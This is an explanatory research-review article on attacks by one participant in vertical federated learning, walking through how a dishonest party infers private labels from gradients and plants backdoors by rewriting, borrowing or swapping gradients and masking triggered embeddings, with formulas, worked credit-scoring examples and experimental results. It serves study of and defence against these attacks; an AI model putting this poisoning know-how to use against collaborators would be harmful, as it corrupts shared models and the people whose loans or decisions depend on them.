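# Backdoor, Noisy-Sample and Missing-Feature Attacks by One Participant in Collaborative Learning

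## How parties train a joint model on split features, and what one of them can corrupt

Vertical federated learning lets several organisations that hold different information about the same people or objects train one machine-learning model together without pooling their records. Each organisation runs its own part of the model on its own data and sends out only the numbers that part produces. The one organisation that knows the correct answers for past cases combines these numbers into a prediction. The method suits organisations from different trades that share customers. WeBank, a Chinese online bank, has used it with an invoice agency to model the financial risk of business clients, according to the survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022).

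Joint training relies on every participant acting honestly. A dishonest participant can train a hidden rule into the joint model, so that records carrying a certain mark get the answer that participant chose. It can also make the model's answers worse by sending noise or nothing.

*Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020) is the first systematic study of hidden rules of this kind in the vertical setting. Its motivating case is a bank that wants a better credit-risk model and an online shop with many of the same customers. Only the bank has labels, the known outcomes that the model must learn to predict. Suppose these labels sort past borrowers into three classes (repaid on time, paid late, defaulted), and that the bank also holds account data while the shop holds purchase histories. The literature calls the bank the active party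 and the shop a passive party. The standard setting has only one active party but may have many passive parties.

### One training step

Before training, the bank and the shop must find the customers they have in common. They usually do this with private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to both sides only the customer IDs that appear in both databases. This still shows the shop which of its customers use the bank, and some later protocols are designed to hide even that. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative in which the parties send encrypted records to a trusted third party, which matches them. Both methods produce two tables with matching rows, one per customer. Real databases rarely match this neatly. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) treated each of 100,000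 real-world databases as a separate party and found a wide gap between their contents and the data that current algorithms assume.

Training then runs in small batches. The bank picks a batch of customer IDs and sends the list to the shop. Each party $k$ feeds its features $x_k$ for those customers into its bottom model $G_k$, a local model with weights $\theta_k$, and obtains for each customer an embedding, a short vector of numbers:

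$$H_k = G_k(x_k, \theta_k)$$

The shop sends its embeddings to the bank. The bank combines them with its own and runs the top model on the result to get a predicted probability for each class. It then compares these probabilities with the true labels to compute a loss $\ell$, which grows as the predictions get worse.

Now the information flows the other way. For every number in the shop's embedding, the bank works out how the loss would change if that number changed slightly. This gradient, $\partial \ell / \partial H_k$, goes back to the shop. Write $g_i$ for the gradient that belongs to customer $i$, and $x_{k,i}$ for that customer's features. The shop multiplies each $g_i$ by the derivative of its own model, adds up the products and adjusts its weights with a step size $\eta$:

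$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta \sum_i g_i \cdot \frac{\partial G_k(x_{k,i}, \theta_k)}{\partial \theta_k}$$

The sum runs over the customers $i$ in the batch. The bank supplies the left-hand factor of each product, and the shop computes the right-hand factor on its own machines. The basic protocol does not check whether the shop multiplied by the gradient it received for that customer or by a different one, and the label-replacement backdoor exploits this.

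The parties repeat the step until the loss stops falling. In some versions they make several local updates between exchanges to reduce communication. Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VFLAIR*, a software library and benchmark for vertical federated learning. Making five local updates per exchange cut the number of rounds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 150 to 113 with about the same accuracy.

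### One prediction

When someone applies for a loan, the bank sends the applicant's ID to the shop. The shop computes an embedding from the purchase history and returns it, and the bank runs the top model. These steps are the same as the forward pass in training, but no loss or gradient is computed.

The bank cannot do this alone, because the shop keeps its own bottom model. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bank cannot simply drop the shop if it comes to distrust it, since doing so typically means rebuilding the whole system. Each loan application also gives the shop another chance to send something false.

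### Two kinds of top model

The survey by Liu and colleagues distinguishes two designs, aggVFL and splitVFL. In aggVFL, the top model is a fixed function. For neural networks, the bank typically adds the embeddings together and applies softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Each embedding therefore needs one score, or logit, per class. In splitVFL, the top model has trainable layers, usually applied to the embeddings joined end to end, and the entries of an embedding need not correspond to classes.

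The choice between aggVFL and splitVFL makes little difference to accuracy. Zou and colleagues measured 97.2% for aggVFL and 97.3% for splitVFL on MNIST, and 88.7% and 88.8% on NUS-WIDE, a collection of images with text tags. The choice makes a large difference to security, as described in the next few paragraphs.

Papers do not always use these names in the same way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, use "aggVFL" for systems where the active party has no features and "splitVFL" for those where it has some, regardless of the top model. Their "aggVFL" experiments use a trainable top model, so the results do not carry over to aggVFL in the usual sense.

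### How a gradient gives away a label

Take aggVFL with softmax, and let $H$ be the sum of the bank's and the shop's embeddings for one customer, with entries $h_1, h_2, h_3$. Softmax gives class $j$ the probability

$$S_j = \frac{e^{h_j}}{\sum_v e^{h_v}}$$

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class $y$. Written out, it has two terms:

$$\ell = -\log S_y = -h_y + \log \sum_v e^{h_v}$$

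Differentiate with respect to $h_j$. The second term always gives $e^{h_j} / \sum_v e^{h_v}$, which is $S_j$ again. The first term gives $-1$ if $j$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j} = \begin{cases} S_j & j \neq y \\ S_y - 1 & j = y \end{cases}$$

Since $H$ is a plain sum, a small change in the shop's embedding changes $H$ by the same amount, so the gradient the bank returns to the shop equals the gradient of the loss with respect to $H$. Its entry for the true class is negative and every other entry is positive, because all probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

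Suppose the model gives a customer probabilities $S = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ and the customer paid late, the second class. The shop receives $(0.2, -0.5, 0.3)$. It can read the label from the position of the minus sign, without statistics or any knowledge of the bank's data. Had the customer defaulted, the vector would have been $(0.2, 0.5, -0.7)$. In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues tried this on systems that simply sum the outputs and recovered the labels with accuracy 1.00 on every dataset they used.

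The trick doesn't work, at least in this simple form, if the bank has trainable layers. The gradient passes back through the top model's weights before it reaches the shop, so each entry becomes a mixture of the three numbers above. With only two classes, the gradient at the top model's output is always a multiple of $(1, -1)$, positive for one label and negative for the other. If the top model is a single linear layer, the gradients that reach the shop therefore point in opposite directions for the two labels. The shop can use this to sort customers into two groups, but it still has to find out which label each group has.

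### What encryption hides, and from whom

The description so far assumes that the parties exchange embeddings and gradients unencrypted. Many deployments protect them with homomorphic encryption, which lets a party do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version. A trusted third party creates the keys and gives each participant the encryption key. The shop encrypts its embeddings, and the bank computes the per-customer gradients on the encrypted values and returns them encrypted. The shop uses them to compute an encrypted gradient for its own weights, adds a random mask and sends the result to the third party. The third party decrypts the result and returns it, and the shop removes the mask and updates its model.

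Under this protocol, the shop reads the gradient of its own weights, averaged over the batch, but never an individual customer's gradient. The bank never reads an individual customer's embedding, and the third party handles only masked values.

Averaging the gradients over a batch often fails to protect the labels. If the last layer of the shop's model takes $M$ inputs and the batch has $B$ customers, the averaged gradient gives $M$ linear equations per class for $B$ unknowns, and the shop knows the coefficients because it computed them. When the coefficients are independent and $B$ is no larger than $M$, the shop can solve for every customer's gradient vector exactly and read the labels from the minus signs. For larger batches, the same paper trains guessed labels until the gradients they imply match the observed ones, and reports recovering over 90% of labels.

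Other systems hide different information. *Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, part of the documentation for the industrial federated learning platform FATE, describes a design with no third party. The passive party encrypts its embedding, so the label holder sees only a weighted and noised combination of it. During the backward pass, however, the passive party itself decrypts the error for its bottom model. FATE's *Hetero NN* describes two options in version 2.0 of the platform. One mixes homomorphic encryption with secret sharing and splits the weights of the joining layer between the parties. The other is faster and disguises embeddings without encryption. To judge what a system that uses homomorphic encryption hides, a reader therefore needs to know which messages it encrypts and who holds the key.

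Encryption does not stop a participant from sending a false embedding, which can be encrypted just like a true one. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* shows that an attacker can even plant a backdoor by swapping encrypted gradients it cannot read.

### The contrast with horizontal federated learning

Most earlier work on backdoors in federated learning concerned the horizontal kind, where participants hold the same features for different people, as two regional banks might. Each participant there has labels for its own customers and a copy of the entire model. In every round a server sends the current model $G^t$ to some participants, each trains it on local data to get a new version $L_i^{t+1}$, and the server averages the changes. With $n$ participants in total, $m$ of them chosen for the round, and a global learning rate $\eta$, the update is

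$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

An attacker in this setting knows nearly everything about the model, but its change is averaged with everyone else's. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) overcame the averaging by scaling up the malicious change until it effectively replaced the joint model. A single attacker, chosen for one round, brought the joint model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants achieved 50% backdoor accuracy, while poisoning the training data alone required 400 to do the same.

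NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names BadNets (2017) as the first backdoor poisoning attack. BadNets put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with the new label. Bagdasaryan and colleagues brought backdoors to federated learning in 2018. Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) alternated between training for the attack and training for stealth, while Xie and colleagues (2020) split one trigger among several attackers. Sun and colleagues (2019) found that limiting the size of updates and adding a little noise reduced the damage. All of these federated attacks assumed that participants had labels and the full model.

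The shop has neither, but nobody averages away what it contributes. Liu and colleagues stressed in their 2020 paper that a horizontal attacker touches only its own share of the data and the server dilutes what it sends, whereas a vertical attacker contributes to every record in every batch. The vertical attacker also remains part of the system after training, while a horizontal participant would take the finished model and use it alone.

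### What a dishonest shop controls and what it lacks

The shop can change its own records, for instance by inventing a purchase. It can train its bottom model however it likes, and multiply, swap or ignore the gradients it receives. It can also bypass its model and send any vector of the right length, or not reply. Zhao and colleagues consider the ability to tamper with embeddings directly an advantage for the attacker, because it avoids limits on raw inputs, such as the valid range of a pixel.

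When the logits are summed, the effect of changing an embedding is easy to compute. Suppose the shop adds 2 to the first entry of its embedding for the customer above. The probabilities go from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ to roughly $(0.65, 0.22, 0.13)$, so the prediction changes from late payer to good risk. With a trainable top model, the shop can't calculate the effect in advance because it doesn't know the model's weights.

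However, the shop has no labels and cannot access the top model, the bank's features or any other party's embeddings. The missing labels are the main obstacle to planting a backdoor, because the attacker has to link its trigger to a class without knowing which samples belong to it. Many attacks therefore begin with label inference, which recovers private labels from gradients or embeddings.

Papers disagree about how much the shop knows about the task. Most attack papers assume the attacker knows at least one customer in the class it is targeting. Liu and colleagues defended this assumption in 2020, arguing that one label is usually not hard to get. Zhao and colleagues reply that the active party has no duty to tell anyone what the classes mean or how many there are, and conclude that no existing attack is feasible for a participant without such knowledge. That seems too strong for aggVFL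 with plain messages, where the embedding has one entry per class and the position of the minus sign shows which class a customer belongs to. Even then, the shop learns only that a customer belongs to class 2, not that class 2 means late payment. A shop that helps a bank with credit scoring could probably guess the task, but a supplier of wearable-device data to an unnamed client might not be able to.

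### Terms for the attacks

A backdoor is a rule that an attacker hides in a model during training. It links a trigger, which is a pattern in the attacker's features or embedding, to an outcome the attacker chose. The model still gives its usual answers for records without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give one particular answer, called the target class. For example, the shop might want the model to classify certain applicants as "repaid on time". (NIST uses "targeted poisoning" more narrowly, for attacks on a few chosen samples.) In a non-targeted attack, the attacker only wants to make the model's answers worse, and doesn't care which wrong class it gives. Adding noise and withholding features are both non-targeted attacks. Zou and colleagues call them "non-targeted backdoors", although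 neither needs a hidden rule.

A training-time attack changes what the joint model learns, through false embeddings or misused gradients. A backdoor is a training-time attack, but it has no effect until the model makes a prediction on a record that contains the trigger. An inference-time attack leaves training alone and changes what the attacker sends when the active party asks for a prediction, so it affects only the queries in which the attacker interferes.

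## The label-replacement backdoor, step by step

The shop in the credit example wants the bank's model to approve certain people. It picks a mark that appears in its own records, such as the purchase of a particular gift card, and tries to make the joint model classify every applicant with that mark as "repaid on time" without changing its other predictions. The shop can't relabel the marked customers because the bank holds the labels, but it can change how it trains its own bottom model. Liu and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can be enough to plant the backdoor.

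In *Defending Label Inference and Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2021), Liu, Yi and colleagues adapted the attack to systems that encrypt their messages and changed how the attacker ties the trigger to the target class. They later revised the paper as *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, and a journal version with Zou as first author appeared in 2022. Zou and colleagues credit the journal version in VFLAIR, where they call the attack the "label replacement backdoor". Other researchers call it gradient replacement.

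The attacker can either work out the true labels of the marked customers and rewrite their gradients, or reuse the gradient of a customer whose label it already knows.

### The objective

Split the training customers into a clean set $D_{\text{cln}}$ of size $N_{\text{cln}}$ and a triggered set $D_{\text{poi}}$ of size $N_{\text{poi}}$. Let $o_i$ be the joint model's prediction for customer $i$, $y_i$ the true label and $\tau$ the target class. The attacker wants the joint model to minimise

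$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{cln}}}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{cln}}} \ell(o_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{poi}}}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{poi}}} \ell(o_i, \tau)$$

The sum over clean customers is the ordinary training loss. The sum over triggered customers is small only when the model assigns them to the target class, whatever their true labels. Each sum is averaged over its own set, so a small triggered set has as much weight as a large clean one. If 600 of 60,000 samples are triggered, each of them counts as much as 99 clean ones.

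If the bank were the attacker, it could compute this loss and send everyone the resulting gradients. Liu and colleagues set that case aside as too easy. But the shop controls only its own weights. For the triggered customers, the bank's bottom model keeps receiving honest gradients and learning their true labels, so the shop's embedding has to outweigh the evidence from the bank's own data.

### Rewriting the label

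Suppose aggVFL uses softmax and unencrypted messages, and the late payer from the earlier example, with probabilities $S = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, carries the mark. The shop receives the gradient $(0.2, -0.5, 0.3)$ and reads the label from the position of the minus sign.

The shop would like the gradient that the bank would have returned if this customer had repaid on time. The probabilities would be the same in that case. Only the place where the bank subtracts 1 would differ:

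$$g^{b}_{j} = \begin{cases} S_j & j \neq \tau \\ S_j - 1 & j = \tau \end{cases}$$

The shop therefore adds 1 back to the second entry and subtracts 1 from the first, which gives $(-0.8, 0.5, 0.3)$. Gradient descent raises a score when its entry is negative and lowers it when its entry is positive. The shop's update now raises this customer's score for "repaid on time" and lowers the other two, whereas the honest gradient would have raised the score for "paid late".

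The rewritten gradient also shrinks as the model's prediction approaches the replacement label. If the model gives this customer a probability of 0.99 for "repaid on time", the first entry falls to $-0.01$ and the shop's weights hardly change.

None of this requires the shop to read the numbers it changes. Write $v$ for the encryption of $v$. Under additively homomorphic encryption, anyone with the encryption key can combine $u$ and $v$ into $u+v$ without decrypting either. The shop has that key, so it can encrypt the number 1 and compute

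$$[[g^{b}_{j}]] = \begin{cases} [[g_j]] - [[1]] & j = \tau \\ [[g_j]] + [[1]] & j = y \\ [[g_j]] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the customer already belongs to the target class, the shop does not change the gradient. In the example, the shop changes the encrypted entries from 0.2 to $-0.8$ and from $-0.5$ to 0.5 without seeing any of these values. It then continues the normal protocol. The third party that decrypts the result sees only masked numbers whether or not the shop changed the gradient, so it has no obvious way to notice the change.

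However, the shop has to know the true class $y$ to add the 1 to the correct entry, and encryption hides the minus sign that would have revealed it. A wrong guess weakens the attack but doesn't reverse it. For example, if the shop believes that the late payer defaulted, it adds 1 to the third entry and gets $(-0.8, -0.5, 1.3)$. The update still pushes the customer towards "repaid on time", but it also keeps the honest push towards "paid late".

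### Recovering labels from a batch average

The shop can read the batch-averaged gradient of its own weights and recover the missing labels from it. Many people had assumed such averages were safe to share. Liu and colleagues state a theorem specifying exactly when the linear equations behind the average determine every label.

Collect the $M$ inputs that the last layer of the shop's bottom model takes for customer $i$ in a vector $a_i$. The averaged gradient for the weights that feed class $j$ is then

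$$d_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_{i,j}\, a_i$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $g_{i,j}$ is entry $j$ of customer $i$'s gradient. Put the vectors $a_i$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$. The theorem says that the shop can recover all labels whenever $B \leq \text{rank}(A)$, since the equations then have exactly one solution for the unknown $g_{i,j}$.

A batch of two customers with two inputs each shows how this works. Let $a_1 = (1, 2)$ and $a_2 = (3, 1)$, and suppose the shop reads an averaged gradient of $(-0.5, 0)$ for the class "repaid on time". Writing $u$ and $v$ for the two unknown entries and multiplying by the batch size, it gets

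$$u + 3v = -1, \qquad 2u + v = 0$$

The only solution is $u = 0.2$ and $v = -0.4$. The entry for customer 2 is negative, so customer 2 repaid on time, and customer 1 belongs to another class. The shop repeats the calculation for the other classes to find customer 1's class.

The rank of $A$ is the number of its linearly independent columns, which can't exceed $B$ or $M$. So the condition fails if the batch has more customers than the layer has inputs. It also fails if two customers have identical purchase histories, because their columns are then identical and the equations determine only the sum of their gradients. The theorem applies only to aggVFL with softmax, where the gradient's sign identifies the label.

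For larger batches, Liu and colleagues turn the problem into a search. The shop invents a label $y'$ and a bank embedding $H'_a$ for every customer in the batch, both starting as random numbers. From these guesses and its own embeddings $H_p$, it computes the averaged gradient that it would have received if the guesses were right:

$$\nabla \ell' = \frac{\partial\, \ell\big(\text{softmax}(H_p + H'_a),\, y'\big)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

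It then adjusts the guesses by gradient descent to minimize $\|\nabla \ell' - \nabla \ell\|^2$, the squared distance from the gradient it actually received. This method, called gradient inversion, copies an earlier attack that reconstructed training images from gradients. The method also assumes aggVFL, since its formula contains the softmax of a plain sum.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gradient inversion recovered 97.7% of labels with batches of 128 and 89.3% with batches of 2,048. Random guessing would recover about 10%. The shop's model for these images was ResNet-18, a standard image network whose final layer normally takes 512 inputs. If the experiment kept that width, the theorem covers batches of 128, but batches of 2,048 are far outside its range, so the 89.3% is the more surprising result.

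Recovery improved at first as the number of classes grew, and the authors suggest this is because more varied labels leave fewer combinations to search through. With very many classes, such as the 81 available in NUS-WIDE, recovery fell again because the search became harder.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues at Peking University found that attacks that infer labels from the embeddings of a trained bottom model failed when the labels no longer followed the natural groupings in the features. They did not test gradient inversion, which does not depend on such groupings.

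Even when the attacker can infer the labels, replacing them takes extra work. The attacker has to run and observe the training process before it can start planting the trigger. In an encrypted system, it then has to keep a record of the label of every customer it wants to poison. Reusing a gradient instead of replacing labels avoids both steps.

### Borrowing a gradient from one known customer

Suppose one of the shop's employees once took out a loan with the bank and repaid it on time. The shop knows her customer ID and her label. The second way of planting the backdoor requires only this one label as outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues were the first to state this requirement, and VFLAIR lists the same minimum.

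In the 2020 version, the shop does the following in every batch:

1. It computes its embeddings and sends them to the bank as usual.
2. If the employee is in the batch, it stores the gradient that comes back for her as $g_{\text{rec}}$.
3. For each customer with the trigger, it throws away the gradient it received and uses $\gamma \cdot g_{\text{rec}}$ instead, where $\gamma$ is the amplification factor.
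4. It updates its weights by the normal rule.

With these substitutions, the shop's update becomes

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta \left( \sum_{i \in \text{clean}} g_i \cdot \frac{\partial G_k(x_{k,i}, \theta_k)}{\partial \theta_k} \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{triggered}} g_{\text{rec}} \cdot \frac{\partial G_k(x_{k,i}, \theta_k)}{\partial \theta_k} \right)$$

The bottom model trains on triggered customers as if the bank had sent the same correction for them as for the employee. These customers have the trigger in common, so the model can most easily make that correction by changing its output when the trigger is present. Clean customers keep their own gradients, which prevent the model from responding the same way to everyone.

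Unlike label rewriting, this does not depend on the form of the top model. Suppose the bank applies one linear layer to the embeddings, and let $w_j$ be the weights through which the shop's embedding affects the score for class $j$. A customer with true class $y$ then produces the gradient

$$g = \sum_j S_j w_j - w_y$$

For the employee, $w_y$ is $w_\tau$, so descending along her gradient moves an embedding towards $w_\tau$, the direction that raises the target class's score. Because the gradient the shop copies already contains this direction, the shop doesn't need to know $w_\tau$ or which class index stands for "repaid on time".

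The bank computed $g_{\text{rec}}$ for the employee's embedding, but the shop multiplies it by the derivative of its own model at the triggered customer's purchase history, so the product is not the gradient of any loss for that customer. The copied gradient also becomes outdated as training continues. Liu and colleagues trained on 60,000 images in batches of 64, or roughly 940 batches per pass through the data. An attacker with only one known image gets a fresh gradient about once per pass and reuses it until the image appears again.

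### Why the attacker amplifies the gradient

The factor $\gamma$ is necessary partly because triggered images are rare. When the attacker marks 1% of the images and the batch size is 64, about half of all batches contain no triggered image. The objective given earlier would weight each triggered image 99 times as heavily as a clean one, but ordinary training weights them equally. Multiplying by 10 makes up part of the difference by raising the combined weight of the 600 triggered images from about a hundredth to about a tenth of that of the 59,400 clean ones.

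Amplification also compensates for the shrinking of borrowed gradients as the joint model improves. Early in training, the model might give the employee the probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, so that in aggVFL the shop stores $(-0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. Later, the model gives her $(0.95, 0.03, 0.02)$, where 0.95 is the probability that she repaid on time. Her gradient is now $(-0.05, 0.03, 0.02)$, a tenth of its earlier size. It shrinks whether or not the model has begun to misclassify the triggered customers. Multiplying it by 10 would restore its original size.

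A third reason is the bank's own data. The bank's and the shop's records probably agree that the employee is a good risk, so her gradient never reflects a bank embedding that favours "defaulted". For an applicant with a history of missed payments, the bank's embedding might favour "defaulted" over "repaid on time" by four points. The backdoor then works only if the shop's embedding favours "repaid on time" by more than four points.

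If $\gamma$ is too large, the triggered customers dominate the shop's updates. Because the bottom model uses the same weights for every customer, its embeddings for clean customers get worse. Liu and colleagues observed in 2021 that at very high values the backdoor still worked but the main task failed. Both the 2020 and the 2021 study settled on $\gamma = 10$, where the backdoor and the main task both did well.

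### When the top model learns too

A trainable top model can adapt to what the shop does, unlike the fixed one in aggVFL. Suppose the shop's model gives marked customers embeddings that look like those of good payers. The bank receives these embeddings under the customers' IDs, and it knows that many of these people paid late or defaulted. If the embeddings differ in any regular way from those of real good payers, the trainable layers can learn the difference and map them to the true labels. Every training batch that includes a marked customer helps to undo the backdoor.

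Liu and colleagues therefore added a second deception. During training, the shop sends the bank a random vector in place of each triggered customer's embedding. It ignores the gradient that the bank returns for that vector and uses the borrowed gradient to train its bottom model on the customer's real features. The top model never receives a triggered embedding during training, so it can't learn which label such an embedding should have. When the bank later makes a prediction for a triggered applicant, the shop sends the real embedding. This resembles the embeddings of the target class, so the top model probably assigns the applicant to that class.

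In the experiments, the random vectors came from a Gaussian distribution with a variance of $10^{-6}$. A typical entry was about 0.001 in size, so the bank received a row of near-zero values for each triggered sample.

To test the masking, the authors gave the bank a top model that concatenated the embeddings and passed them through a layer of 32 nodes before the output. The masked attack failed on MNIST and succeeded on NUS-WIDE. The paper does not explain the difference. The top model may have relied more on the attacker's features in NUS-WIDE, where the attacker held the text tags and the other party held only image features. In MNIST, each party had half of every digit. Two datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, but the NUS-WIDE result shows that a bank can't rely on trainable layers alone for protection.

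### The swap in the 2021 version

In 2021, Liu and colleagues dropped the stored gradient. In their version, the shop pairs a triggered customer with one of a few customers whose class it knows, and swaps their data during the forward pass. If the employee is in the current batch, the bank asks for her embedding and the shop sends the triggered customer's instead. The bank combines it with the employee's account data, compares the prediction with her label, "repaid on time", and returns a gradient under her ID. The shop multiplies this gradient by $\gamma$ and applies it to the triggered customer. Liu and colleagues call this stealing an identity.

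This gradient suits the attack better than the one from 2020 because the bank has computed it for a triggered embedding and a target-class label. If the model assigns this combination the probabilities $(0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$, the gradient is $(-0.7, 0.4, 0.3)$. The shop would have obtained the same gradient by rewriting the label, except that the account data belong to someone else. The gradient is also up to date, and it shrinks only when the model starts to accept the triggered embedding as that of a good payer.

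The swap also affects what a trainable top model learns. In the 2020 version, the top model receives triggered embeddings with their true labels unless the attacker hides those embeddings. In the 2021 version, it also receives them with the target label, under the known customers' IDs. The attacker can still send random vectors when the bank asks for the triggered customers' embeddings. The top model then receives triggered embeddings only with the target label, and its training should strengthen the backdoor.

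The swap needs a known customer in the batch. Without one, the 2021 algorithm changes nothing, whereas the 2020 algorithm can keep reusing an old gradient. This may be why the 2021 study assumed ten known samples of the target class instead of a minimum of one. The shop must still amplify the gradient, because the known customers' account data come from people who really are in the target class. The gradient is therefore smaller than the shop needs for an applicant with unfavorable bank records.

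The shop can carry out the whole procedure without decrypting any messages. It can send an encrypted embedding under the wrong ID, match the encrypted gradients to customers by their position in the batch, and multiply those gradients by 10.

### The experiments

In the 2020 study, an active party held only the labels, and two passive parties, one of them the attacker, held the features. The 2021 study mostly used one active party, which held labels and features, and one passive party, which was the attacker. The table shows how each study chose its triggers.

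| Dataset | Attacker's features | Trigger | Triggered training samples | Triggered test samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | Half of each image | Four white pixels near the bottom right corner | 600 of 60,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| NUS-WIDE, 5 classes | 1,000 text features | Last text feature equals 1 | 152 of 60,000 | 102 of 40,000 |
| CIFAR, 20 classes (2021 only) | Half of each image | Two green and two magenta pixels near the bottom right corner | 100 of 10,000 | 20 of 2,000 |

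For MNIST and CIFAR, the researchers painted the trigger onto randomly chosen images. The four-pixel trigger on MNIST follows the design of BadNets. Because the images were chosen at random, about a tenth of the marked MNIST images already showed the target digit, and a model without a backdoor would classify most of those as the target class.

The NUS-WIDE experiment is closer to what a real shop might do. The attacker altered no data and used a tag that some images already had as the trigger, just as the shop might choose a gift card that some customers had already bought. Fewer than 1% of the samples had the tag (the counts for 2020 come to about 0.25%), so a drop in accuracy on them would barely show up in an ordinary test. Of the 152 tagged training images, 125 showed animals and only 3 showed buildings. The target class was "buildings". None of the 102 tagged test images showed a building,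 so every "buildings" prediction among them was an error.

With a fixed top model, the main task and the backdoor both reached high accuracy in 2020 over a range of values for $\gamma$. On NUS-WIDE, the model's average score for "buildings" on tagged images rose well above its scores for all other classes. In 2021, the backdoor's accuracy exceeded 90% for some values of $\gamma$ while accuracy on the main task stayed high. The CIFAR figures come from only 20 triggered test images, so each image changes the result by five percentage points.

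The 2021 study also tried the attack with several colluding parties, an idea borrowed from the split triggers that Xie and colleagues had used in horizontal federated learning. The researchers divided each CIFAR image equally among four parties. One was the active party, and the other three were the attackers. Each attacker placed a single coloured pixel in the corner of its part, so the full trigger had three pixels, compared with the four used by the lone attacker.

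The joint attack was much stronger than the single-party attack, despite the smaller trigger. But the three colluders held three quarters of each image, while the lone attacker held half, and a larger share of the features would probably have strengthened the attack in any case. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that spreading a trigger over several parties makes it more effective.

### A later retest

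Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, ran gradient replacement again on larger and more varied data as a comparison for an attack of their own. They marked 1% of the training samples and averaged over several choices of the known target sample. The results were much more uneven than the early papers suggest:

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success rate |
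|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 81.0% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 79.6% | 73.0% | 19.2% |
| BHI (breast tissue images) | 91.9% | 88.5% | 98.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.6% | 82.0% | 52.0% |

The attack almost always succeeded on the tissue images and usually failed on ImageNet. The success rate on the IMDB film reviews makes the attack look more effective than it was, because IMDB has only two classes, positive and negative, in equal numbers. If the triggered reviews were a representative sample of both, a model with no backdoor would have put about half of them in the target class.

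Xuan and colleagues also found that the outcome depended strongly on which target sample the attacker knew. This is plausible for the stored-gradient version, which uses the gradient direction from a single sample for every triggered one. An unusual customer's gradient could point in a poor direction, and the gradient for a customer the model learns very quickly would be very small. An attacker who knows only one target label can't switch to a better sample.

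Main-task accuracy fell by between three and seven points, far more than the early studies suggested. Xuan and colleagues attribute the loss to the random vectors, which deprive the active party of useful input during training. But only 1% of the samples had random vectors, which seems a small share for such a large drop, so the amplified gradients may also have contributed. The team was promoting a rival method and had no particular reason to tune this one, so a more careful attacker might get better results. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 benchmark can't resolve this because it covers nine later attacks but not this one.

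## Later training-time backdoors: finding target-class samples and planting the trigger

In the label-replacement backdoor, the shop's training works against the true labels, and a trainable top model can use those labels to undo the backdoor. The main attacks published since 2023 avoid this conflict. The shop looks for customers who actually repaid on time and plants the trigger in what it sends for them. The bank's labels for these customers are correct, so the bank's training links the trigger to "repaid on time".

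Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. An attacker who controls the labels can instead use dirty-label poisoning, adding the trigger to samples from other classes and relabelling them, as BadNets did. The shop can't relabel anyone, so if it added the trigger to defaulters, the top model would learn to associate the trigger with default.

In clean-label poisoning, training may give the trigger very little weight because the top model can classify target-class samples correctly without it. A good payer's records, for example, already contain plenty of evidence that she is a good payer. After finding target-class samples using few or no labels, the attacker must therefore make the trigger more predictive of the label than the ordinary features.

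The poisoning rates in this literature can make the share of the target class that is altered look smaller than it is. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. Poisoning 1% of the dataset means altering 500 images. In a clean-label attack these should all come from the target class, so the attacker alters a tenth of that class.

### Swapping embeddings and measuring the gradient

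Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, assume that the shop knows the label of one customer in the target class. This could be the employee who repaid her loan on time. To test another customer $i$, the shop first sends that customer's real embedding and records the gradient $g_i$ that the bank returns. The next time the customer appears in a batch, the shop sends the employee's embedding under the customer's ID and records the new gradient $\hat g_i$. It concludes that the customer is a good payer if

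$$\frac{\|\hat g_i\|}{\|g_i\|} \leq \theta \quad\text{and}\quad \|g_i\| \leq \mu$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector and $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds.

The test works because a larger loss usually produces a longer gradient. In aggVFL, for example, a late payer's honest gradient might be $(0.06, -0.10, 0.04)$, with length 0.12. When the employee's embedding replaces his own, the model's probabilities for him become $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, which favour "repaid on time". His label is still "paid late", so the gradient becomes $(0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$, with length 1.07, and the ratio of the two lengths is almost 9. For someone who did repay on time, the employee's embedding fits the label, so the gradient stays about as short as before.

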